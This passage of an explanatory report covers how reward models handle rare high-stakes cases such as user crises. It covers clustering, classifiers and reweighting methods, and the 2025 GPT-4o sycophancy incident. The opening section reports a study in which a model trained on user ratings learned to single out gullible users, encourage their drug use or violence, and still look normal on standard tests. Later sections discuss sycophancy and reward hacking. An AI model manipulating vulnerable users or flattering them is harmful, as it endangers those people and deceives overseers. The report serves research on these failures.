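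Neural networks can learn to treat a small group of cases differently, though the clearest demonstration involves harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with no separate reward model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence. Some users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged these urges, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and encourage their urges, while still giving other users appropriate advice.

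Each user's description was different, so a table of separate scores could not have done this. The model had to generalise across descriptions to find what the vulnerable users had in common. Correct feedback might be learned just as selectively, which would help developers who have only a few good examples of a rare case. But bad feedback on a rare group is a danger for the same reason, and here the other 98% of users did not dilute its effect. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often seemed no worse than before training.

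However, 2% is 200 times the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and the simulated users were probably easier to tell apart than real people are. None of these experiments measures how well a reward model judges a new kind of emergency after training on, say, ten others, and the answer can't be derived from the worst-case theorems. Until someone measures it, confidence that a large network will generalise well to emergencies is mostly extrapolated from its performance on ordinary tasks.

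### A hypothesis about separate circuits

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) hypothesizes that reward models fail on rare cases because they develop separate circuits, or groups of neurons that together perform some function, for rare preferences. These circuits would receive few training examples, so their contributions to the score would be overconfident and inconsistent, and a policy could exploit them. Liu had earlier reported a similar pattern in language models, which process rare words and word fragments with scattered groups of neurons that activate specifically for them.

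Liu states that the error on rare cases is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the error on common cases. The second grows with the square root of the ratio of rare-case circuits to rare examples. The third reflects how differently the rare-case and common-case circuits behave. If this bound holds, collecting four times as many rare examples would halve the second term but leave the third unchanged. Liu doesn't prove the bound, and the paper contains no experiments.

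The proposed method first looks for neurons whose average activity differs between rare and common cases. It then alters those neurons' activity to check whether the reward changes. Finally, it generates training examples that strongly activate the weakest circuits, penalises erratic activity in them, and gradually gives rare examples more weight. Parts of the proposal are unsettled. For instance, Liu describes high consistency within a circuit as a sign that a policy could exploit it, but in the vulnerability formula, low consistency is the problem.

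Liu acknowledges that real networks may not divide their work so cleanly and that finding circuits in the largest models takes a lot of resources. A researcher could run a simple test of the basic idea by switching off the supposed rare-case neurons in an existing reward model. If its accuracy fell as much on everyday pairs as on rare ones, the circuits would not be separate as Liu proposes. Until someone runs such a test, the hypothesis gives developers no reason to choose one remedy over another.

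### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Liu also argues that reward hacking is fundamentally a failure to generalise to rare cases. An incident at OpenAI fits that claim only in part. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

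Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming too agreeable. It presents this as an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

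OpenAI's account does not establish that the user signal outweighed the primary signal because it had more data. Thumbs ratings are free to collect from hundreds of millions of users, while careful judgements by trained annotators are expensive, but OpenAI does not say how much data lay behind either signal or that its primary signal came from a small dataset. When a developer combines separate reward signals, it also chooses their weights, so the number of ratings does not determine a signal's influence. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point from a flattering reply and the user signal gives it 3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery loses 0.6 points overall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it gains 0.2. A million more ratings would make the estimate of users' preference more precise but would not change either result.

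The ratings were also biased in a way that more data would not fix. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that, when optimisation is weak, agreement with users' false beliefs becomes more common if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections. It also shows that, under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can matter more than the averages.

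Under the formula given earlier, a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response half a point higher than every correction. Agreement rises to 41% when λ is 1 and to 76% when λ is 4. This increase occurs even if the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and captures annotators' preferences perfectly, because the annotators themselves prefer agreement. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

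Rarity had more to do with the harm and with OpenAI's failure to notice the problem. Flattery merely irritates most people who ask about a cover letter, but it can be dangerous to someone with delusions. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026) describes GPT-4o as beloved by many users but controversial for its sycophancy and for real-world harms linked to some conversations. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, reports associated long exchanges with GPT-4o with seven suicides, a murder-suicide, and a mass shooting, and OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits. Those reports don't establish that the model caused the deaths, and they concern GPT-4o in general rather than the few days of the April update.

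OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. Its general evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the positive signals from users, which were more plentiful, outweighed the testers' concerns. It later called that the wrong decision.

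More crisis conversations in the preference data might have protected some of the most vulnerable users, but they would not have corrected a signal that favoured agreement on every subject. For this kind of bias, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the policy more sycophantic than it was at the start.

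## How can rare cases be found in a large pool of data?

A developer who wants more crisis conversations in its training data may already have thousands of them in its chat logs, scattered among ordinary messages. If one message in 10,000 qualifies and an annotator reads one a minute, finding a case by reading at random takes about 167 hours. Developers therefore use software to narrow the search.

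### Clustering step by step

Clustering can start without a description of the cases it should find. One example is Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

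A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts can see how many conversations each group contains and colour the groups by another attribute, such as the score from a safety classifier.

With preference data, a developer can embed the prompts alone or the prompts together with their responses. Embedding the prompts alone would group all disk clean-ups together, whether the agent deleted temporary files or a backup. Including the responses might separate these two cases, but most of their text would still be the same.

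Clio can cluster conversations cheaply, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 (Tamkin and colleagues). In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, it recovered the correct broad category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can find common topics, but it doesn't show that Clio would find a category with only a dozen members.

*TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a China Telecom team used clustering to select reward model data for TeleChat, a family of language models. The team gathered prompts from annotators and internal testers, sorted them into 300 categories, and embedded them. Within each category, the team chose the number of clusters by the elbow method, which usually means adding clusters until another one barely reduces the distances between the prompts and their cluster centres. For the reward dataset, the team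 selected the prompt nearest each centre and some random prompts from the same cluster. It kept the rest for reinforcement learning.

Choosing the prompt nearest each cluster's centre helps rare topics, because a cluster of ten prompts supplies one prompt, just as a cluster of 10,000 does. But it favours the most typical prompt within each cluster. Suppose 1,000 prompts about medicine doses form one cluster, and five come from people planning an overdose. The central prompt will probably be a routine question. If the team also draws 50 prompts at random from that cluster, it has only about a 23% chance of including any of the five. He and colleagues don't compare their selection with a purely random one, so the net effect on unusual cases is unknown.

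### What clusters miss

Embeddings mostly capture topic and style, which predict stakes as poorly as task categories do. If someone with a headache and someone planning an overdose type the same question about tablets, their messages have the same embedding, and no algorithm can separate them without the rest of the conversation. Clio summarises whole conversations, which helps if the summary mentions the user's distress.

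A group's size is also a poor guide to its importance. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion chatbots, found that harassment and violence made up most of the flagged exchanges, while self-harm was rare. But its individual cases included self-harm prompts that the chatbots did not reliably deflect.

Some researchers add information about a model's mistakes. *AIA²* (2026) combines text embeddings with measures of the model's loss and uncertainty to group similar texts on which the model behaves similarly. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) had a language model judge whether each chatbot response worsened a simulated crisis. It also clustered the harmful responses separately to describe the different ways chatbots failed. Both approaches need a reliable label or judge, which a developer may not have for unusual cases.

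Very rare cases may not get their own cluster, because k-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between texts and their cluster centres. Suppose 100,000 ordinary prompts lie evenly along a line of length 2, and 100 crisis prompts lie together 10 units from its middle. If the number of clusters increases from one to two, giving the second cluster to the crisis prompts reduces the total by about 10,000, but splitting the ordinary prompts in half reduces it by about 25,000. The best two-cluster solution therefore splits the ordinary prompts, even though the crisis prompts would look like a separate group on a plot.

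Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues found in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) that standard clustering of images often missed small groups, even when they were well separated. They instead over-clustered the data, dividing it into more groups than seemed necessary, and then filtered out the spurious ones. Over-clustering a pool of chat logs also creates more groups to inspect.

Privacy rules can remove the small groups that remain. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or separate accounts, since a very small group might identify someone, so a developer can't rely on its final output to reveal a danger that has affected only three users.

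### Hidden subgroups

Slice discovery is the search for groups of examples on which a model performs badly. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than reward models. Sohoni and colleagues' method, George, trains an image classifier, clusters its internal representations of the images within each class, and then retrains it to do better on the cluster where it performs worst.

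In a task to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions, George found a medically important group that nobody had labelled in advance. In 70% of runs, it separated out a cluster of benign images in which at least 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy to diagnose. The share was below 7% in every other cluster. The classifier performed worse on these harder lesions, but its good overall result had hidden this.

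Results for rare groups were more mixed. Sohoni and colleagues removed most of the 8s from a dataset of handwritten digits, so that 8s made up 1.2% of their class. In 80% of runs, George found a cluster that contained at least 74% of the 8s, and at least 54% of the images in that cluster were 8s. Men appeared in 6% of the photographs of blond people. One cluster contained 88% of those men, but they made up only 14% of its members. Embeddings from a model trained on a much larger image collection raised the share of men in the cluster to 93%, but the cluster contained fewer of the men, and these embeddings gave worse final results on the other datasets.

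*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) tested slice discovery in 1,235 settings with a known hidden group. Its own method identified 36% of the groups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. The settings covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The "rare" groups in these tests made up 1% to 10% of their class, so even the rarest were about 100 times as common as ChatGPT messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

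*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups errors by the training examples that influenced them, aiming for each group to contain predictions that are wrong for the same reason. In principle, this could group cheerful replies to a grieving user with cheerful replies to a manic one, if the same training pairs had taught the reward model to favour cheerfulness. Clustering by topic would probably separate them.

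Slice discovery needs examples of a model's errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the search requires separate data. For a reward model, the useful examples are labelled pairs kept out of training on which its preference differs from the annotator's. A random held-out set of 10,000 pairs would contain only about one case of psychosis or mania, which is too few to reveal a pattern of errors.

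A group of errors can also mislead, because a model may do badly on the examples an algorithm has grouped together but well on the full set that shares their theme. For example, twelve errors on messages from nurses on night shifts might suggest that a reward model misjudges nurses, even if it judges hundreds of other messages from nurses correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes this problem and recommends using slice discovery to suggest hypotheses, then collecting all the matching examples to test them.

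### Searching from a written list of harms

A developer that knows which harms it is looking for can build a classifier for each. The main difficulty is false alarms, which also make prevalence hard to estimate. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of other messages (its specificity). If 1,000 of a million messages (0.1%) are real cases, it will catch 950 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only 8.7% of its flags will be correct.

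| Real cases in a million messages | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Review time per case found, at one minute per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 12 minutes |
| 100 (0.01%) | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 106 minutes |

The classifier is still very useful. At a prevalence of 0.01%, finding a case by reviewing its flags takes about a ninetieth of the time that reading at random would. But human review will usually cost more than computation.

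A second classifier could check the flags from the first. At 0.1% prevalence, if it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave about 900 real cases and 100 false alarms, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. But real classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, such as flagging crime novels. If the second one removed half of the false alarms, 15% of the remaining flags would be correct.

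A stricter threshold also saves review time, but it usually discards the less obvious cases first. When filtering TeleChat's pretraining data, He et al. instead set their safety filter to catch as much harmful material as possible, accepting many false alarms. They noted that the flagged material could be used in reinforcement learning.

Missed cases are hard to count. In the 0.1% example, the classifier misses 50 cases among about 989,000 unflagged messages, or about one in 20,000. An annotator who checked 1,000 unflagged messages would probably find none and might wrongly conclude that the classifier missed nothing.

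Building a classifier also takes labelled examples. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced the number needed by having software choose which examples an annotator should label. They tested this on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Choosing the examples on which the classifier was least certain generally worked best. For one group of comments, called "disagree", labelling 250 of the 12,504 available examples gave 85.8% accuracy.

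Classifiers easily learned to recognize groups with shared vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, from a few hundred labels. Classifiers for some groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Crisis messages may be closer to the second kind, since people express despair in very different words. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare groups, because a classifier that never flags anything would score almost 100%.

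Clustering can help find harms that are missing from a developer's written list. Anthropic's analysts used Clio to look for cases where their existing safety classifiers flagged too much or too little. A cluster with worrying content and low classifier scores may mean that the list needs another entry. But for harms that a developer already knows about, a classifier seems the better starting point, because it can find a case even if the pool contains no similar ones.

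### Searching inside the reward model

The reward model's internal activity can also indicate which preference pairs matter. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often recognise what these features represent. One feature in the study responded to personal data and privacy, and another to cybercrime.

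Their autoencoder had 16,384 features. To find those relevant to safety, Shi and colleagues added up each feature's activity over all the chosen responses and over all the rejected ones, and calculated:

contrast = (chosen total − rejected total) / (chosen total + rejected total + C)

C, the average combined total across features, stops nearly inactive features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the safety relevance of the features with the strongest contrast, and the team kept 32 with the highest rating. It scored each pair, adjusting for length, by how much more the chosen response activated the safe features than the rejected response did, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones.

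Shi and colleagues tested the scores by changing the data and training new reward models. When they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring 5% of pairs, the smaller model's safety result on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 92.30 to 71.76, but its result on ordinary chat did not fall. Reversing a random 5% had almost no effect on safety. The method therefore found pairs with an unusually large influence on the reward model's safety judgements.

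Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the smaller model's safety result to 94.20 and the larger model's from 94.86 to 96.46. This evidence is weaker because reversing a random 0.5% of labels, which should not help, also raised the smaller model's result by 0.94 points, so chance could explain a sizeable part of the gain. Removing more pairs brought no further improvement, and Shi and colleagues suggest that doing so discards rare but informative boundary cases.

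Some low-scoring pairs look correct. In one, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen response gives writing advice, while the rejected one treats the request as being about poisoning and refuses. The pair scores −1.39, although it is a useful example against over-refusal. A low score therefore justifies inspecting a pair but not deleting it.

The contrast formula also gives low scores to features for rare harms. Suppose C is 1,000. A common feature with totals of 1,500 on chosen responses and 500 on rejected ones has a contrast of 0.33. A rare feature with totals of 20 and 0 is active only on chosen responses, but its contrast is just 0.02, so GPT-4o may never rate it. If the reward model doesn't represent a kind of harm at all, the autoencoder can't find a feature for it.

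### Conflicts between the reward model and the policy

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for prompts on which the reward model disagrees with the base policy, the policy before reinforcement learning. Disagreement means that the reward model gives high scores to responses that the policy considers improbable, or low scores to probable ones. For each prompt, they sample several responses, eight in their main experiments, and calculate a conflict score for every response:

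conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

Standardising a value means subtracting the average for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. A response whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1.5 standard deviations below average has a conflict score of 3.5. The method selects a prompt if the two models rank its responses differently enough and the average conflict score exceeds a threshold. Annotators then judge the responses, and the developer trains the reward model further on those labels.

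For the safety experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the policy on seven of the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF and the reward model on eight, with one category in common. Neither was trained on the other five. In one of these, environmental damage, the reward model gave a reward of 3.91 to a response that explained how to hide the dumping of toxic chemicals. The new feedback came from models rather than human annotators.

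In this experiment, selecting pairs by conflict produced a safer policy than selecting them at random. At the strictest threshold, training on a safety model's feedback on the pairs selected by conflict gave the policy an average harm score of −2.90, where lower is safer. The score was −0.64 with the same number of random pairs and 3.92 after ordinary training without extra feedback. However, the score with random pairs also improved, from 2.27 at the loosest threshold to −0.64 at the strictest, even though fewer pairs were used. Something other than conflict must therefore account for part of the trend.

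The method would often miss a rare bad response to an ordinary prompt. If the policy produces it once in 10,000 attempts, eight samples have a 0.08% chance of including it. Even when it appears, the prompt's average score can be too low for the prompt to be selected. Suppose seven responses have the same reward and probability, and the eighth has a much higher reward and a much lower probability. The eighth has a conflict score of about 5.3, but the prompt's average is 1.3, below the loosest safety threshold in the main results, 1.4. Selecting prompts by their highest score instead would fix the averaging problem.

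Errors that both models share are harder to detect. Liu and colleagues assume that agreement carries little risk because the base policy is strong. But if both models favour an enthusiastic reply to the sleepless user with a business plan, they don't conflict, so the method won't send the prompt to an annotator. A classifier for signs of mania might flag the conversation, but only if someone had put mania on the list.

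## Do oversampling and reweighting help?

Once a developer has found crisis conversations among its preference pairs, the easiest remedy is to make them count for more in training. Oversampling shows them more often, and reweighting multiplies their loss. Either can prevent the trade-off described earlier, in which a change to the reward model lowered the loss on 999 everyday pairs by 0.01 each and raised it on one crisis pair by 2. If the crisis pair counts five times, that change raises the total loss by 0.01 instead of lowering it, so training no longer makes it.

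A weight of five is enough in that example. In real data nobody knows the right weight, and the common formulas for choosing it give very different values.

### Dividing 100,000 draws

Suppose 100,000 preference pairs fall into clusters of 90,000, 9,900 and 100, and training draws 100,000 pairs in total. Under random sampling, each pair appears about once, and the smallest cluster supplies 0.1% of the draws.

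Inverse-frequency weighting gives each pair a weight of 1/n, where n is the size of its cluster. A pair in the smallest cluster then has 900 times the weight of a pair in the largest, and all three clusters have the same total weight. Sampling can achieve the same balance by choosing a cluster with equal probability and then a pair from within it. Each cluster gets 33,333 draws, so each rare pair appears about 333 times, while more than 60% of the largest cluster never appears.

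Square-root sampling is milder because it chooses a cluster with probability proportional to √n, which gives a ratio of 300 to 99.5 to 10. The smallest cluster receives 2.4% of the draws, and each of its pairs appears about 24 times.

Effective-number weighting, which Cui and colleagues introduced for image classification in 2019, assumes that each further example from a cluster adds less new information than the one before. It gives each example a weight of 1 divided by the cluster's effective number:

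effective number = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β)

The developer sets β between 0 and 1. At 0, every example has the same weight, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. With β at 0.9999, a cluster's effective number cannot exceed 10,000. The largest cluster has an effective number of 9,999 and the smallest has 99.5, so a rare pair gets about 100 times the weight of a common one, compared with 900 times under inverse frequency.

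*Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes ClusterClip, which starts by sampling equally from each cluster but drops a cluster once its texts have appeared a set number of times. With a limit of five, the smallest cluster drops out after supplying 500 draws and the middle one after supplying 49,500. The largest supplies the other 50,000.

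| Method | Draws from the 90,000 pairs | Draws from the 9,900 pairs | Draws from the 100 pairs | Times each of the 100 pairs appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 90,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 1 |
| Equal sampling, limit of five | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 5 |
| Square-root sampling | 73,260 | 24,300 | 2,440 | 24 |
| Sampling by effective-number weights, β = 0.9999 | 77,720 | 13,600 | 8,680 | 87 |
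| Equal sampling, no limit | 33,333 | 33,333 | 33,333 | 333 |

The limit also concentrates the crisis pairs at the start of training. The three clusters are equally likely to be drawn at first, so the smallest one uses up its 500 draws within roughly the first 1,500, and the remaining 98.5% of training contains no crisis pairs. By the end, the reward model could lose some of what it learned from them. A developer who wants five repeats would probably do better to spread them over the whole run.

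The effect of equal sampling also depends on the number of clusters. Shao and colleagues divided one of their datasets into 2,000 clusters. If a developer did the same with 100,000 preference pairs, each cluster would get 50 draws, and a cluster of 100 crisis pairs would appear half as often as under random sampling.

Multiplying the losses by inverse-frequency weights should have the same average effect as equal sampling, but the training steps would be much more uneven. About 88% of random 128-pair batches would contain nothing from the smallest cluster. In a batch with exactly one such pair, that pair would carry about 80% of the total weight and so determine most of the step. Oversampling therefore seems safer when the weights are this large.

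The formulas also don't account for stakes, so they treat 100 pairs about Baroque lutes the same as 100 pairs about suicidal users. A developer could multiply the weights by an estimate of harm, but the weights quickly become extreme. If 0.1% of pairs concern cases where a mistake does 10,000 times the usual harm, those pairs would get 91% of the total weight. The reward model would learn little about ordinary requests, and it might start to favour over-refusal.

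### How many repeats are too many?

The best evidence on repetition comes from outside reward modelling. Shao and colleagues used no preference data. They tested their method by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on mathematical text, code and scientific papers, and separately by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on instructions paired with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Setting and test | Random sampling | Equal sampling | Equal sampling, limit of five |
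|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: MATH | 6.52 | 7.62 | 7.90 |
| Pretraining: MMLU | 48.84 | 49.98 | 51.05 |
| Pretraining: GSM8K | 25.55 | 26.00 | 24.79 |
| Fine-tuning: OpenBookQA | 79.80 | 78.20 | 81.40 |
| Fine-tuning: MT-Bench | 6.60 | 6.75 | 6.90 |
| Fine-tuning: GSM8K | 61.49 | 58.83 | 58.68 |

Clipped sampling beat random sampling on most tests, but it did worse in both settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This may be because these problems resemble text in the large clusters. With a fixed number of draws, each extra draw of rare text replaces a draw of common text.

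Without the limit, equal sampling repeated some fine-tuning clusters more than 30 times. Shao and colleagues attribute its weaker scores to the resulting overfitting. They also varied the limit in pretraining. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were higher when each text could appear up to five times than when it could appear only once or more than ten times.

These tests measure general ability, so they don't show whether the models improved on the material in the smallest clusters. Repetition might also harm reward models more or less than language models. But 333 repeats is about ten times the level at which Shao and colleagues saw damage, and any wrong label would also be repeated 333 times. Until someone runs the same test on reward models, between five and 24 repeats looks like a more sensible starting point.

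### Letting errors set the weights

Cluster size is a poor guide to where a reward model needs help. It may already judge lute advice well after three examples, in which case extra weight on lutes is wasted. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues developed, instead raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, state it as a problem with two opposing choices. Training looks for the parameters that make the following quantity as small as possible:

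the largest possible value of ω₁ × loss₁ + ω₂ × loss₂ + … + ω_m × loss_m

Here loss₁ is the average loss in group 1, m is the number of groups, and the weights ω add up to 1. If there are no other restrictions on the weights, the weighted loss is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so training minimises only that group's loss.

Implementations usually adjust the weights gradually. After each step, they multiply every group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the three clusters start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, with the highest loss in the smallest cluster. With η at 1, one update raises that cluster's weight from 33% to 46%. Ten updates would raise it to 99% if the losses stayed the same, but in practice the cluster's loss falls as training concentrates on it, and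 weight then shifts to whichever group has the highest loss.

Giving more weight to groups with higher loss works badly if the reward model can memorise a small group. A large network can easily fit 100 crisis pairs almost perfectly. The loss on them then drops close to zero and the weight shifts to other groups, even if the reward model still misjudges every crisis it hasn't seen. A group with contested labels causes the opposite problem. If half of the annotators prefer each response, the average loss can't fall below 0.693 unless the reward model memorises individual labels, so that group may keep receiving weight that would be more useful for crises.

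The developer also has to define the groups in advance. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, avoid this by reweighting individual pairs within each training batch. They choose the weights that maximize the batch's loss, subject to a limit ρ on how far the weights may move from equal, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes. In a batch of ten pairs, each starts with a weight of 0.1. With ρ at 0.2, the weights of the two pairs with the lowest loss fall to 0, and the weight of the pair with the highest loss rises to 0.3. With ρ at 1, the pair with the highest loss gets all of the weight.

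Mandal and colleagues trained reward models this way from a 2-billion-parameter language model, using 400,000 pairs from a collection of public preference datasets. They tested the models on RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Permitted shift ρ | Safety | Reasoning | Average over all four categories |
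|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 0.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| 0.8 | 56.5 | 47.4 | 54.1 |
| 1.0 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best average is 0.6 points above standard training, and the standard errors are 0.4 and 0.5, so chance could explain the difference. The gain comes almost entirely from reasoning. Safety, the category closest to high-stakes cases, did not improve at any setting, and with the largest shift the reward model did about as well as random guessing.

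Training also seems to have become unstable once ρ reached 0.4. In one run at that setting, the reward model scored at least 71% on every reasoning subset, but the five-run average for reasoning was 52.1%, so some of the other runs must have gone very badly. One possible reason is that in a batch of ten pairs, a large ρ lets a single pair dominate each step, and the pair with the highest loss may be mislabelled or unusual.

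Mandal and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models, using 5,000 examples and applying the same ρ in both stages. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the policy scored 66.9 after standard training, 68.1 with ρ at 0.1 and 66.2 with ρ at 0.2. With ρ at 1.0, it still scored 66.4, even though reward models trained at that setting averaged less than 50% on RewardBench. If a nearly useless reward model makes so little difference, either the policy changed very little in training or the test is a poor measure of what it learned. Either way, these policy results can't show whether the reweighted reward models were better targets.

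Direct preference training still worked with much larger shifts. On the same test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the score rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at ρ = 0.8, then fell to 64.5 at ρ = 1.0. A setting that works for direct preference training can therefore make a reward model much worse.

### Adaptive sampling by accuracy

A developer can also react to accuracy instead of loss. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, did this for a reward model built on Llama 2 7B. They had GPT-4 assign pairs from a public dataset to six qualities: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Each pair went to the quality on which its two responses differed most. The six qualities started with equal shares of each batch, and after every 128 steps each share changed as follows:

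new share = old share + η × (average accuracy − accuracy on this quality)

For example, suppose the reward model ranks 60% of the tone pairs correctly and averages 75% across all six qualities. With η at 0.5, the share for tone rises from 16.7% to 24.2%. The share stops growing once the model's accuracy on tone reaches the average.

Wu and colleagues tested rebalancing on deliberately unbalanced data, in which four qualities each had ten times as many pairs as tone or specificity. Sampling all six equally reached only 70% to 95% of the adaptive sampler's performance. Mixing all the data without balancing did much better on depth and accuracy but failed on tone and specificity. This is direct evidence from a reward model that rebalancing can help small groups, and that adjusting each group's share during training can work better than fixing it at the start.

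The groups are very different from crises, though. Tone and specificity each made up about 2.4% of the unbalanced data, which is about 240 times the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of psychosis or mania. Nearly every response also has a tone, so a reward model can learn something about tone from pairs in the other groups, but it can't learn much about mania from pairs about unrelated topics such as recipes.

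Wu and colleagues found that adaptive sampling on the full dataset raised the RewardBench score from 68.55 to 71.52. But it barely changed how often the reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, which was 46.6% of the time without adaptive sampling and 46.4% with it. The sampler had no group for harmful requests, so nothing directed extra training towards them.

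A developer who did add such a group would need held-out pairs to measure accuracy on, and a rare group has few pairs to hold out. With 20 held-out crisis pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 10 points, so the sampler would raise and lower the share of crisis pairs partly in response to chance.

### Class weights in a medical task

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested class weighting on rare labels in a practical task, again with direct preference training and no reward model. Their system, PVminerLLM2, labels passages in patient messages with codes such as shared decision-making or social circumstances. They made the preference pairs by introducing a realistic mistake into a correct set of annotations.

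A message can have several codes, so they based its weight on the rarest one:

weight of a message = the largest value of 1/n among its codes

Here n is the number of times a code occurs in the training data. In practice, they used the effective-number version of this formula.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, class weighting raised the F1 score for codes from 70.24 to 72.43. F1 combines the share of the model's codes that are correct with the share of correct codes it finds. The model had scored 76.97 before preference training, so weighting recovered only about a third of the drop. A different component, which keeps the probability of correct annotations from falling during training, raised the score to 77.88 without class weights. Using all the components together gave 81.40.

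Fodeh and colleagues attribute the modest effect of weighting to messages with several codes. If a message contains one rare code and two common ones, giving it more weight increases the influence of all three. Preference pairs have a similar problem. A crisis conversation may also contain small talk and formatting, and a larger weight also strengthens what the reward model learns from those.

The complete system's largest improvement was 27.9 points, on a code with 163 occurrences. It improved by 3.4 points on the rarest code, with 108 occurrences, and got worse by 4.8 points on one with 162. These changes reflect all the components together, so they are weak evidence about weighting alone, but rarity evidently didn't determine which codes benefited. The imbalance was also small, since the most common code occurred only about six times as often as the rarest.

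### Changing which responses appear

The remedies so far change how much each existing pair counts. A developer who generates responses can also choose which ones to compare. This is more useful when the prompt is common and the dangerous response is rare, as with the agent that deletes a backup.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common way of making preference pairs. A developer samples N responses to a prompt, then labels the best one as preferred and one of the others as rejected. The reward model needs training on mediocre responses as well as the best ones.

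Their analysis shows why in a simplified version where the rejected response is an independent sample. For each response, let F be the share of samples that score no higher than it. If every individual response is improbable, their result implies that a reward model with unlimited data would separate two responses by approximately

score gap = (N − 1) × log(F of the better response ÷ F of the worse response)

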